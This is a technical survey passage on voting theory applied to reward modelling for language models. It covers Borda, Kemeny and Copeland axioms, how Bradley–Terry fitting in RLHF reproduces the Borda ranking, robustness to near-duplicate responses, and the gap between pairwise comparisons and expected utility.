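### Axioms for Borda and for Kemeny

Other arguments for the rules start from axioms, which are conditions that a good rule ought to meet whether or not there is a true ranking. In 1974 Young gave four that single out Borda's rule. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, state them for full rankings:

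- Neutrality: renaming the options changes nothing except the names in the result.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each place a at least as high as b, so does the combined group, and it places a strictly higher if either group did.
- Faithfulness: with only one voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- Cancellation: if every pair of options is tied, the result is a tie among all the options.

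Consistency does most of the work. Borda's rule meets it because the combined group's scores are averages of the two groups' scores, weighted by size. Kemeny's rule doesn't, as two equally large groups can show:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(a,b) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| p(b,c) | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| p(c,a) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| Kemeny ranking | a, b, c | a, c, b | b, a, c |

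The majorities in each group form a cycle. Kemeny's rule breaks it by overriding the smallest majority, which puts a first. When the two groups are combined, there is no cycle and b beats both other options, so Kemeny's rule puts b first.

Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that Kemeny's rule does meet a weaker kind of consistency. If two groups have the same Kemeny ranking, the combined group has it too. They proved that Kemeny's is the only neutral rule that combines this property with a condition based on Condorcet's majority principle. *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990) points out that axioms can justify the procedure Condorcet derived from probability.

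Kemeny's rule puts a Condorcet winner first because moving such an option up past any other increases the agreement. Jiang and colleagues add that, unlike Borda's, the Kemeny ranking stays consistent when options drop out. This is guaranteed only for options at the top or bottom of the ranking. If removing the last option allowed a better order of the rest, that order with the last option still at the bottom would already have been a better ranking. Removing an option from the middle can change the order of the others. In the 40–35–25 example, the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, and removing b leaves c ahead of a by 0.60 to 0.40. Borda's ranking can change even when the top or bottom option drops out. In the 60–30–10 example, it is b, a, c, and removing c puts a ahead of b.

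Some rules use this last effect to reconcile Borda with Condorcet. Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats. At each step, Nanson's rule removes every option with a score of one half or less. Neither can eliminate a Condorcet winner, whose score is above one half whichever other options remain. In both worked examples, the two rules remove c first and then prefer a to b. Goto and Nakada mention that the University of Melbourne has used such rules. The city of Marquette, Michigan, also used one but gave it up in 1933 because the counting was too complicated.

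These rules give up consistency in exchange for the protection. Goto and Nakada prove that every rule in a broad class of repeated Borda eliminations violates consistency. In their example, six voters produce the order (a, b, c). Twelve more voters, split equally among the rankings (b, a, c), (c, b, a) and (a, c, b), produce a three-way tie on their own. All eighteen together produce (b, a, c).

Borda's supporters and Condorcet's disagree mainly about whether the twelve voters should have changed the result. The twelve seem neutral, since each option comes first, second and last equally often among them. But eight of them prefer b to a, and a rule based on majorities has to take that into account.

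### Maskin's defence of Borda

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for ranking three or more options meets all four of a set of conditions that look reasonable. The most restrictive is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of x and y to depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. It is meant to stop a weak option from spoiling the chances of a similar, stronger one. *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example in which Donald Trump wins with 40% of first choices, although 60% of voters prefer John Kasich to him, because Marco Rubio takes some of Kasich's support.

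Maskin argues that Arrow's condition not only prevents spoilers but also stops a rule from using evidence of how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose 45% of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. Borda's rule puts x first. If the 45% move z to the bottom, so that they rank the options x, y, z, the rule puts y first. This breaks Arrow's condition, since nobody has changed their mind about x and y. But z's position between x and y was evidence that the 45% strongly preferred x to y.

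The argument for this assumes that an observer knows nothing that distinguishes the three options in advance, and that a voter's utilities for them are three numbers in some unknown order. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is the whole range of the three numbers. Otherwise, it is only part of the range. The expected gap between x and y is therefore larger when z is in the middle.

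Maskin replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one, which lets the order of x and y also depend on how many options each voter places between them. Moving a spoiler from the bottom of someone's ranking to the top still can't affect the result, because it isn't between the other two in either position. Maskin then proves that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this condition, accepts all possible rankings, treats voters alike and options alike, responds positively when an option rises, changes its results continuously as the shares of voters change, and is weakly consistent. Weak consistency means only that if several groups have exactly the same strict ranking, its top option must also be the top option for all the groups together.

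Whether consistency is needed depends on the number of options. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that meet the weaker independence condition and the other basic requirements but often disagree with Borda's. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that no such rules exist for four or more options. In that case, for any finite electorate, the independence condition and equal treatment of voters and of options allow only Borda's ranking, its reverse or a permanent tie. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences leaves only Borda's ranking. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters with an axiom that limits how much a small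 change in preferences can affect the outcome.

### Near-duplicates

Maskin's argument about strength of preference works only if the observer cannot tell the options apart in advance, which is doubtful when some options are copies of others. Suppose a beats b in 60% of contexts, and we add b′, a slightly worse version of b that ranks just below it in every context. The Borda sums are then 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for b′, so adding the copy makes b the winner instead of a. In the 40% of contexts where b beats a, b′ lies between them only because it is always just below b, so its position is not evidence of how strongly b is preferred to a.

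Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases depends on how developers sample responses, not on what people prefer.

The other rules put a first in this example, with or without the copy, because a is a Condorcet winner. But when there is a cycle, some of them are vulnerable too. Adding a copy of c to the 40–35–25 example, ranked just below c in every context, has these effects:

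| Rule | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | b first | b and c tie for first |
| Copeland | all three tie | b and c tie for first |
| Kemeny | a first | b first |
| Maximal lottery | a 0.5, b 0.2, c 0.3 | no change |

Kemeny's result changes because the ranking a, b, c now contradicts two majorities of 0.60, one for c over a and one for the copy over a. The best ranking is now b, c, the copy, a, which has less total disagreement because it contradicts only the majority of 0.65 for a over b. The maximal lottery gives the copy zero probability, since the copy loses to c in every context and does no better than c against a or b.

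### The cost of computing a ranking

Borda and Copeland scores require only one pass through the table, and standard linear programming finds a maximal lottery quickly. Kemeny's ranking is much harder to compute. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Finding the best one is the same NP-hard problem that makes it hard to describe the linear ordering polytope briefly. According to Jiang and colleagues, it remains NP-hard even when the data are just four rankings of many options.

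*Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding only the top option of the Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard. However, for any fixed margin of error, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a ranking within that margin of the best one. With a handful of options, a computer can check every ranking.

### Which rules need only the pairwise table?

All five rules can be computed from p alone. The Condorcet winner and the Copeland score depend only on which option wins each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, voting theorists use the label C2 for rules that require only the pairwise table.

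First-choice voting, which picks the option ranked first in the most contexts, cannot be computed from p. Two populations from earlier show why. One splits evenly between the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, and the other between b, a, c and c, a, b. In both populations p is one half for every pair, but option a is ranked first in half the contexts of the first population and in none of the second. Instant-runoff voting has the same problem, because it begins by eliminating the option with the fewest first choices.

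These two populations also show that Borda's rule is the only scoring rule that can be computed from p. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking, and Borda's uses equal steps between positions. Suppose a rule gives 1 point for first place, t for second and 0 for last. In the population with rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, option a averages one half and option b averages t. In the population with rankings b, a, c and c, a, b, option a averages t and option b averages one half. A rule computed from p must put a and b in the same order both times, so t must be one half, which makes the steps equal.

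With more options, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring positions. If a, b and c fill those positions in the orders just described and every other option stays where it is, the two populations again have identical tables. The points for the middle position must therefore lie halfway between those for the positions above and below it. Since this holds throughout the ranking, the difference in points between one position and the next must always be the same.

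The restriction matters when each comparison comes from a new context that nobody records. These data determine p but nothing else about the rankings. A developer could collect any number of comparisons and still not know which response the most people would rank first.

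## What does fitting a single utility score to the averages compute?

Developers who train language models on human comparisons fit one score to each response and then train the model to favour responses with high scores. They rarely choose a voting rule, but fitting the scores combines comparisons from mixed contexts into one ranking. With enough data and scores that can vary freely, this is the ranking that the Borda count would produce.

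### The usual practice

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score s. Developers fit it by minimising a loss, which for one recorded comparison is

log(1 + e^(s(loser) − s(winner)))

This loss is 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The scores with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the data most likely under the Bradley–Terry model.

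The second step changes the language model. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard objective as rewarding a high average score and penalising drift from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βs), where s is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. β sets how strongly the scores count, so when it is large, even a small difference in score has a large effect.

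Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO boosts one response more than another whenever the two-step method would.

### Why the fitted order is Borda's

The result needs three assumptions. The data are unlimited, so a wins exactly a fraction p(a,b) of its comparisons with b. Each option can have any score, regardless of the others' scores. The two options in each comparison are drawn independently from the comparison distribution, in which option x has probability q(x).

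B(a), the sum of q(x) · p(a,x) over all options x, is the probability that a beats a randomly drawn opponent, counting a comparison of a with itself as a tie. If all options are equally common, B ranks them in the order of their Borda scores. The short proof that the fitted scores do the same roughly follows Halpern and colleagues.

Let σ be the logistic function, so that the model's prediction for a over x is σ(s(a) − s(x)). At the best fit, no small change in s(a) can reduce the loss. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that the predictions for a are right on average:

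sum of q(x) · [σ(s(a) − s(x)) − p(a,x)] = 0

The predicted win rate of an option with score t is f(t) = Σₓ q(x) · σ(t − s(x)). The condition then becomes B(a) = f(s(a)). The function f is the same for every option and increases with t because σ does. So a has a higher fitted score than b exactly when B(a) is higher than B(b).

The proof doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. The scores only have to reproduce each option's overall win rate, so any two tables with the same win rates get the same scores. For example, the 60–30–10 table has the same Borda sums (1.2, 1.3 and 0.5) as a table in which a and b are evenly matched, a beats c with probability 0.7 and b beats c with probability 0.8. According to *To stay discovered* (2018), the fit replaces the lost detail with the Bradley–Terry table, which has the highest entropy of all tables with the given win rates. This means roughly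 that its predictions are as uncertain as the win rates allow.

The ranking can depend on the choice of the logistic curve. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Bradley–Terry is the only paired-comparison model whose fit uses only the number of wins. Other curves give some comparisons more weight than others. If we raise p(a,b) in the 60–30–10 table from 0.60 to 0.65, a and b have equal Borda scores and Bradley–Terry gives them equal fitted scores, but Thurstone's normal curve still puts b slightly ahead.

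The best-fitting scores can be infinite. If an option wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives the condition for a finite and unique solution. It amounts to requiring that the options cannot be split into two groups where no option in one ever loses to an option in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a penalty on squared scores. If all pairs are equally common, the penalty adds a multiple of s(a) to the right side of B(a) = f(s(a)). That side still increases with s(a), so the scores still give the Borda order.

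### From chess to language models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, 23 years before Bradley and Terry. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) notes that he applied it to the New York chess tournament of 1924. Zermelo also gave a method for computing the strengths v = e^s. It starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces each player's strength by

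(wins of a) / (sum over opponents x of games(a,x) / (v(a) + v(x)))

If all strengths start at 1 and every pair plays equally often, the first step makes each player's strength proportional to their number of wins. In the 60–30–10 example, a's strength becomes 2.4 times c's, and b's becomes 2.6 times c's. These ratios are 2.78 and 3.11 after the second step, and their final values are 2.79 and 3.23.

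*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes the familiar fact that Bradley–Terry ranks chess players by their number of wins when everyone in a tournament plays everyone else. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the proof to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and two later writers restated it, but all of them assumed the model was true. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues stated the link with Borda's rule in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF and hidden contexts, where the result matters most because the model is usually false.

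### Fitting the 60–30–10 example

If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. Option b ranks first, although a beats it in 60% of contexts.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| c over a | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Each prediction is too low by the same amount, 0.136, because the fitted model must match every option's total. If it underestimates a's wins over b, it must overestimate a's wins over c by the same amount, and the same holds for b and c. The errors are the circular part of the table, which no set of scores can represent.

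The fitted scores rank the options b, a, c, which predicts the winner in 63% of comparisons, while the ranking a, b, c predicts it in 70%. Kemeny's ranking is by definition the one that predicts the most comparisons correctly. The fitted ranking can differ from it because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't count wrong predictions.

Training can then magnify the small gap between a and b. Suppose the original language model produces a, b and c equally often. With β = 1, the trained model produces b 46% of the time and a 40%. With β = 10, it produces b 81% of the time, a 19%, and c almost never.

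### The choice of comparisons

The order of a and b also depends on which other options appear in the data. The difference B(a) − B(b) is

(q(a) + q(b)) · (p(a,b) − ½) + sum over other options x of q(x) · [p(a,x) − p(b,x)]

The first term is the direct comparison between a and b, weighted by their combined share of the data. The second term compares how a and b each do against the other options. In the 60–30–10 example, the difference is 0.1 − 0.4 · q(c), so b outranks a only if c makes up more than a quarter of the comparison distribution. With three equally common options, c makes up a third, so b outranks a. A developer whose language model rarely produced c would find that the same people rank a above b, and collecting more data wouldn't reveal the problem.

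Shirali and colleagues give an example where the order of the top two responses flips when the share of a third response rises from 2% to 4%. The order is this sensitive because the top two are nearly tied in direct comparison, at 49.8% to 50.2%. They also used answers from 5,101 people in a Pew Research Center survey about buying electric cars to estimate utilities for each political group, then calculated the Borda ranking of the five possible answers. The top answer changed when they moved a fifth of the comparison distribution from some answers to others. The survey contained no pairwise comparisons, so this result depends on their model of how people choose.

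The proof fails if some pairs of options are compared more often than independent draws would imply. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of a with b and of b with c, in equal numbers. The model can then fit both win rates exactly, which puts a above b, even though b won 65% of its comparisons and a won only 60%. Bradley–Terry corrects for b having had an easier opponent in c, as it would in a chess league with an uneven schedule. The correction assumes that a would also do well against c, which hidden contexts can make false.

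Developers often choose pairs another way, by sampling N responses to a prompt, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies this method for a judge with a single fixed utility, so no context is hidden. If the loser comes from a separate draw, the fitted scores put the responses in the right order. But when there are many possible responses, a response's score is approximately N − 1 times the logarithm of the share of responses it beats. With N = 4, a response that beats 90% of the others scores 1.8 more than one that beats half of them. With N = 16, it scores 8.8 more. The gap depends on N and the share of responses each one beats, not on how much better one is than the other.

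### Near-duplicate responses

Paraphrases change the comparison distribution without adding new preferences. Suppose a developer adds two exact paraphrases of b to the 60–30–10 example, and judges are indifferent between all three versions. The share of c then falls from a third to a fifth, and a overtakes b for first place. Adding the slightly worse copy of b described earlier had the opposite effect.

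In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit isn't robust to near-duplicates, and they propose weighting the responses. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if the space is a unit square, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) leaves the original with a weight of 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

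The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted win rates. In the example with two paraphrases of b, b and its paraphrases would split b's original weight, so c's share would stay at about a third and b would stay first.

The guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly, so that judges split almost evenly between near-duplicates. This need not hold when contexts have no random error. In the earlier example with a and b, the added copy always ranks just below b. Even if b and its copy share b's weight, the weighted win rates are 0.575 for b and 0.55 for a, so adding the copy still makes b the winner. Real judges would often miss such a small difference, so the assumption is more plausible for people than for the idealised model.

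Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of judge, who weighted food, art and romance differently. After the researchers added near-duplicates, the standard fit gave art the highest average score instead of romance. The scores under the weighted fit hardly changed. They say this is one example of the problem and doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

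Weighting also replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Halpern and colleagues point out that the result depends on the space, the distance measure and the region of responses considered. In the 60–30–10 example, b comes first only if c occupies more than a quarter of the space, and c's share doesn't depend on people's preferences.

### Majority labels and squared error

Before fitting, some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this. With enough judgements per pair, every p(a,b) above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. An option's win rate is then the share of its opponents that it beats by majority, so the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as Copeland's rule. In the 60–30–10 example, this puts a first.

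A few judgements per pair may not be enough to change the winner. With three judges, a 60% majority in the population wins the vote 65% of the time, and a 90% majority wins 97% of the time. The Borda sums in the example become 1.296 for a and 1.324 for b, so b still comes first. With five judges, the sums become 1.365 and 1.309, and a overtakes b. A developer who collects one label per pair gets Borda's rule, and the result moves towards Copeland's as the number of labels per pair grows.

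Changing the loss can also change the rule, but squared error still gives the Borda ranking. The scores that Jiang and colleagues fit to the margins by least squares are the win rates on a different scale, whereas Bradley–Terry scores only have the same order as the win rates. According to Shirali and colleagues, identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, uses the Borda score as its objective.

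### Losses designed to imitate Kemeny and Copeland

An and colleagues design losses that are meant to reproduce other voting rules. Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's. Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

1 / (1 + e^(d/τ))

where τ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 if the scores put the pair in the right order and close to 1 if they don't, so the total approximately counts the disagreements between the scores and the data. As τ approaches zero, the best scores give the Kemeny ranking, or the closest available one if the reward model can't represent it. In the 60–30–10 example, a therefore comes first.

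The Soft Kemeny loss is harder to minimise than the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no local minima other than the global one when each option's score can vary freely. Once a pair's scores are far apart in the wrong order, changing them slightly barely affects the Soft Kemeny loss, so ordinary training may never correct the order. Changing the formula can't remove this difficulty in general, because a fast, reliable way to minimise the loss would also find Kemeny rankings, which is an NP-hard problem.

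The Soft Copeland loss is

−tanh[k · (σ(d/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2) · d²

The first part rewards a correct order, but the reward levels off as the gap grows. The number k sets how sharply it levels off. The second part keeps the scores finite.

An and colleagues say that this loss corresponds to Copeland's rule, but their theorems don't establish it. One theorem considers a single pair and shows that the score gap that minimises the loss favours the majority's choice. The same is true of Bradley–Terry, which still produces Borda's order when one set of scores has to fit several pairs. The other theorem starts from scores that have already been fitted and shows that a certain formula counts how many others each option outscores. These are wins within the learned ranking, so the result would hold for any ranking, including a bad one.

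To see which rule the loss follows, we have to add it up over all pairs. Write m(a,b) for the margin p(a,b) − p(b,a), and g for the tanh curve. Each pair then contributes

−m(a,b) · g(s(a) − s(b)) + (λ/2) · (s(a) − s(b))²

If λ is very small, the scores spread out until g is almost flat, and only the order of each pair matters. The total is then lowest for Kemeny's ranking, the one whose pairs have the largest sum of margins. If λ is large, the gaps between scores stay small and g is almost a straight line. Completing the square then turns the total into a squared error on rescaled margins, and minimizing it gives Borda's order. For intermediate λ, the loss mixes Borda and Kemeny.

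Neither extreme need agree with Copeland. Suppose there are five options:

- Option a beats b, c and d with probability 0.51 each, but loses to e with probability 0.90.
- Option e beats b, but loses to c and d, all with probability 0.51 for the winner.
- Option b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, also with probability 0.51.

Every set of three options satisfies the triangle condition, so hidden contexts can produce this table. Copeland's rule puts a first, with three wins and one loss. Borda's rule puts a last, and every Kemeny ranking puts e above a. The Soft Copeland loss therefore doesn't pick Copeland's winner at either extreme.

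The experiments don't settle whether Soft Copeland approximates Kemeny's rule. An and colleagues generated preferences among 5, 7 and 9 options, some from a single set of utilities and some with cycles, and fitted a free score to each option. In a separate test, they drew the comparisons from mixtures of contexts. Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, Soft Copeland did so when the winner was stable, and Bradley–Terry often failed to. But Kemeny's rule also chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so an approximation to it would be expected to give the same results as Soft Copeland.

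Surprisingly, Bradley–Terry's reported ranking was far from Kemeny's even when the preferences came from a single set of utilities. Borda's and Kemeny's rankings agree on such preferences, so the gap presumably comes from the sampling or the optimisation, not from the difference between the rules.

### One formula for every response

So far, each response has had its own score, set separately from the others. Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has judged, so they compute all scores with one formula. Changing the score of one response therefore changes others too.

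In the simplest version, the model represents each response by a list of numbers called features and scores it by a weighted sum of them, which limits the possible rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. Only two of the six rankings are possible, and neither puts the middle response first. If the feature is length, no weight can rank medium-length answers first, even if everyone prefers them.

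*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weighted-sum model can score b above a even when every judge prefers a and, for each judge, some choice of weights would reproduce that judge's ranking. The theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry's. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact. This can't happen when each option's score is free, because if a beats b in every context, a also does at least as well as b against every other option and so has a higher Borda score.

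A small example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this reversal happens. Two thirds of judges care only about thoroughness, and one third care only about politeness. All pairs of options are equally common.

| Response | Thoroughness | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
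| f | 2 | −10 | 0.25 |
| g | 40 | −60 | 0.79 |

Every judge prefers e to d because e is better on both features, but e has the lower score. The fitted weights are about −0.025 for thoroughness and −0.030 for politeness, so the model penalises both qualities that judges want.

This happens because judgements record which response won but not by how much. Response g is far more thorough than f, while f is only slightly more thorough than e, yet in both cases the more thorough response wins two thirds of the time. A positive weight on thoroughness large enough to put f well above e would put g much too far above f. The model fits better overall with a positive weight on rudeness, which raises both f and g, and a negative weight on thoroughness, which keeps g from rising too far. The comparison of e with d has little influence on the fit because the two responses have nearly the same features.

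Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible formulas don't remove the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with suitable limits on their weights, some set of responses and judges produces the same failure. Their polynomial construction uses more responses as the degree grows, from 4 for a weighted sum to 112 for degree 10. These worst-case results prove that the failure can happen but don't show that it is common. Large reward models also learn their features during training, while the weighted-sum analysis keeps the features fixed.

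Thousands of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when responses are judged against a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better on all three should score higher.

They propose choosing the comparisons differently. For weighted-sum scores, they prove under some further assumptions that the fitted scores preserve unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The example above meets neither condition, since its differences range from about 1.4 to 72 units and most of them point roughly the same way. Even with comparisons chosen this way, the fitted scores can contradict majority preferences. It is also unclear how closely a real dataset could meet these conditions, since developers can choose which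 responses to compare but have less control over what a language model produces.

Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and add a separate correction to each response's score. They compute the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, after dropping enough majority preferences to break any cycles. These corrections can't be used to score new responses, so their second method also penalises the weighted sum for each pair it puts in the wrong order. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices, this weighted sum violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

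### Do richer features help?

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features can make a reward model worse. They split its excess loss, the loss beyond what perfect knowledge of p would give, into two parts. The first part arises when the features don't distinguish between different responses. The second arises when no single score can fit the preferences among the responses they do distinguish, as when those preferences form a cycle. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second.

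In their example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and they form Condorcet's cycle with probabilities of 2/3. A model given only the first feature must assign the first and third responses the same score. With both features, a model can score all three differently, but it still can't fit the cycle.

In this example, however, the total excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison whether the model sees one feature or two, because its best prediction is still one half for every pair. Adding the second feature only moves the loss from the first part to the second.

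With unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding features can't raise the lowest possible total loss, because the model can always ignore them. In experiments with synthetic preferences and with real data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. Any increase beyond that point must come from something this argument leaves out, such as limited data, imperfect optimisation or a restriction on the scores. Their split of the total loss shows that better features can't remove the part caused by cycles, which comes from using a single score.

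## When do the averages agree with expected utility?

In the college-advice example, most students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, while a minority badly needs the information. These illustrative utilities fit that description:

| Students | Share | Answer that mentions the grant | Answer that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 20 | 0 |
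| Expected utility | | 4 | 0.8 |

The answer that leaves out the grant wins with probability 0.8, but the answer that mentions it has five times the expected utility. If low-income students valued the information at 2 instead of 20, the answer that leaves it out would have the higher expected utility, but the comparisons would be the same.

Ratings would distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people report their utilities as numbers, fitting one score per option by least squares gives the expected utility, whatever the hidden contexts are. This assumes that one student's 20 means the same as another's.

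With two options, the majority depends on the median difference in utility, while expected utility depends on the mean. Leaving out the grant is better by 1 for 80% of students and worse by 20 for the other 20%, so the median difference is +1 and the mean is −3.2. The two measures can disagree only if the differences are lopsided.

### When contexts affect every option alike

For more options, Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the Borda order, and therefore the order of the fitted scores, always matches expected utility. The condition is that an option's utility in a context equals its expected utility plus an error, and that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. This distribution can have almost any shape.

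Under this condition, the probability that a beats c is

p(a,c) = G(ū(a) − ū(c))

where ū is expected utility and G gives the probability that the difference between two errors falls below a given value. G is the same curve for every pair, so this is a fixed-utility model with expected utility as the fixed utility. In such a model, the Borda order always follows the utilities.

The condition is plausible when the contexts are momentary errors of judgement. It is much less plausible when the contexts are people or criteria, because some options divide opinion more than others. In the college example, the utility of the answer with the grant varies by 20 between students, while that of the other answer varies by only 1.

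When the errors have unequal spreads, the Borda order can differ from the order by expected utility, even if every error is normally distributed. Suppose a, b and c have expected utilities of 0.1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Then a beats b with probability 0.504 and c with probability 0.544, while b beats c almost every time. So b has the highest Borda score, although a has the highest expected utility.

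### Percentiles in place of utilities

An identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove explains these disagreements. Define an option's percentile in a context as the share of the other options that it beats there, with ties counted as one half. Then

Borda score of a = average over contexts of a's percentile

The Borda score averages a's wins over contexts for each opponent, and then over opponents. Averaging over opponents first gives a's percentile in each context. The order doesn't change the result, so the Borda score is a's average percentile over contexts. Expected utility instead averages a's utility over contexts.

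Percentiles compress extreme values. If the utilities in a context roughly follow a bell curve, moving an option from the average to one standard deviation above it raises it from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. Moving it from two standard deviations above the average to three adds only about 2 percentile points, although both moves raise expected utility by the same amount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. From 0.8 upwards, an option's utility was twice its number in half the contexts and zero in the other half, so every option's expected utility equalled its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda score, which drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at option 0.8. Option 1 has the highest expected utility but the same Borda score as option 0.45.

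Whether this compression is a fault depends on where the extreme utilities come from. For low-income students the utility of 20 is real, and ignoring its size harms them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Percentiles limit those people's influence, since nobody can rank an option above first or below last, and would also limit the damage from a wildly mistaken rating.

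But they don't stop people from misreporting their preferences to change the result. If the contexts in the 60–30–10 example are people, Borda's rule picks b, though 60% of them like a best. If slightly more than a sixth of that 60% falsely rank b last, a wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who understand the rule may have a reason to do this.

### Why no method can recover expected utility

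A better fitting method can't solve the problem, because comparisons don't contain the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with the pair of cases described earlier. Option a is always worth 0, while b is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 in the first case, and 1 or −3 in the second. b beats a half the time in both cases, but its expected utility is higher than a's in the first and lower in the second.

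Suppose a method takes unlimited comparisons and returns a score for each option. Both cases produce the same data, an even split between a and b, so the method returns the same scores in both. It is wrong in the second case if it scores b above a, and wrong in the first if it scores a at least as high as b. Choosing at random doesn't help much, since no random method can be right more than half the time in both cases.

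Large majorities have the same problem. If a beats b by 1 unit in 99% of contexts but loses by 100 units in the other 1%, b has the higher expected utility. Without some limit on the utilities, only a unanimous result proves that one option has the higher expected utility.

### When every majority is right

Borda's rule can fail to choose the option with the highest expected utility even when every majority favours the option with the higher expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with their 60–30–10 example, where expected utility and the majorities both rank the options a, b, c, but Borda's rule puts b first. Choosing b instead of a lowers the expected utility from 6 to 2.8.

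The percentiles explain why:

| Share of contexts | a's lead over b in utility | a's lead over b in percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −3 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 3.2 | −0.05 |

In the first row, b ranks directly below a, so a's lead of 7 units counts as half the scale. In the second row, c ranks between them, so b's lead of 3 units counts as the whole scale. As Maskin argues, the position of c is evidence of how strong a preference is if we know nothing else, but here it is misleading.

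### How much utility can be lost?

A method that can't always find the best option might still find one that is nearly as good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the result can be, using a measure from voting theory called distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility that any option offers, divided by the average utility of the option the method chooses. A distortion of 1 means the method chose the best option, and a distortion of 3 means its choice provides a third of the highest average utility. A method's overall distortion is its highest distortion over all populations.

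Their model puts every utility between 0 and 1 and assumes that people make errors. A person with utilities u(a) and u(b) picks a with probability

σ(η · (u(a) − u(b)))

where σ is the logistic function. The number η sets how reliably people pick the option they prefer. Each person therefore follows a Bradley–Terry model, but different people have different utilities, so the population as a whole need not follow one.

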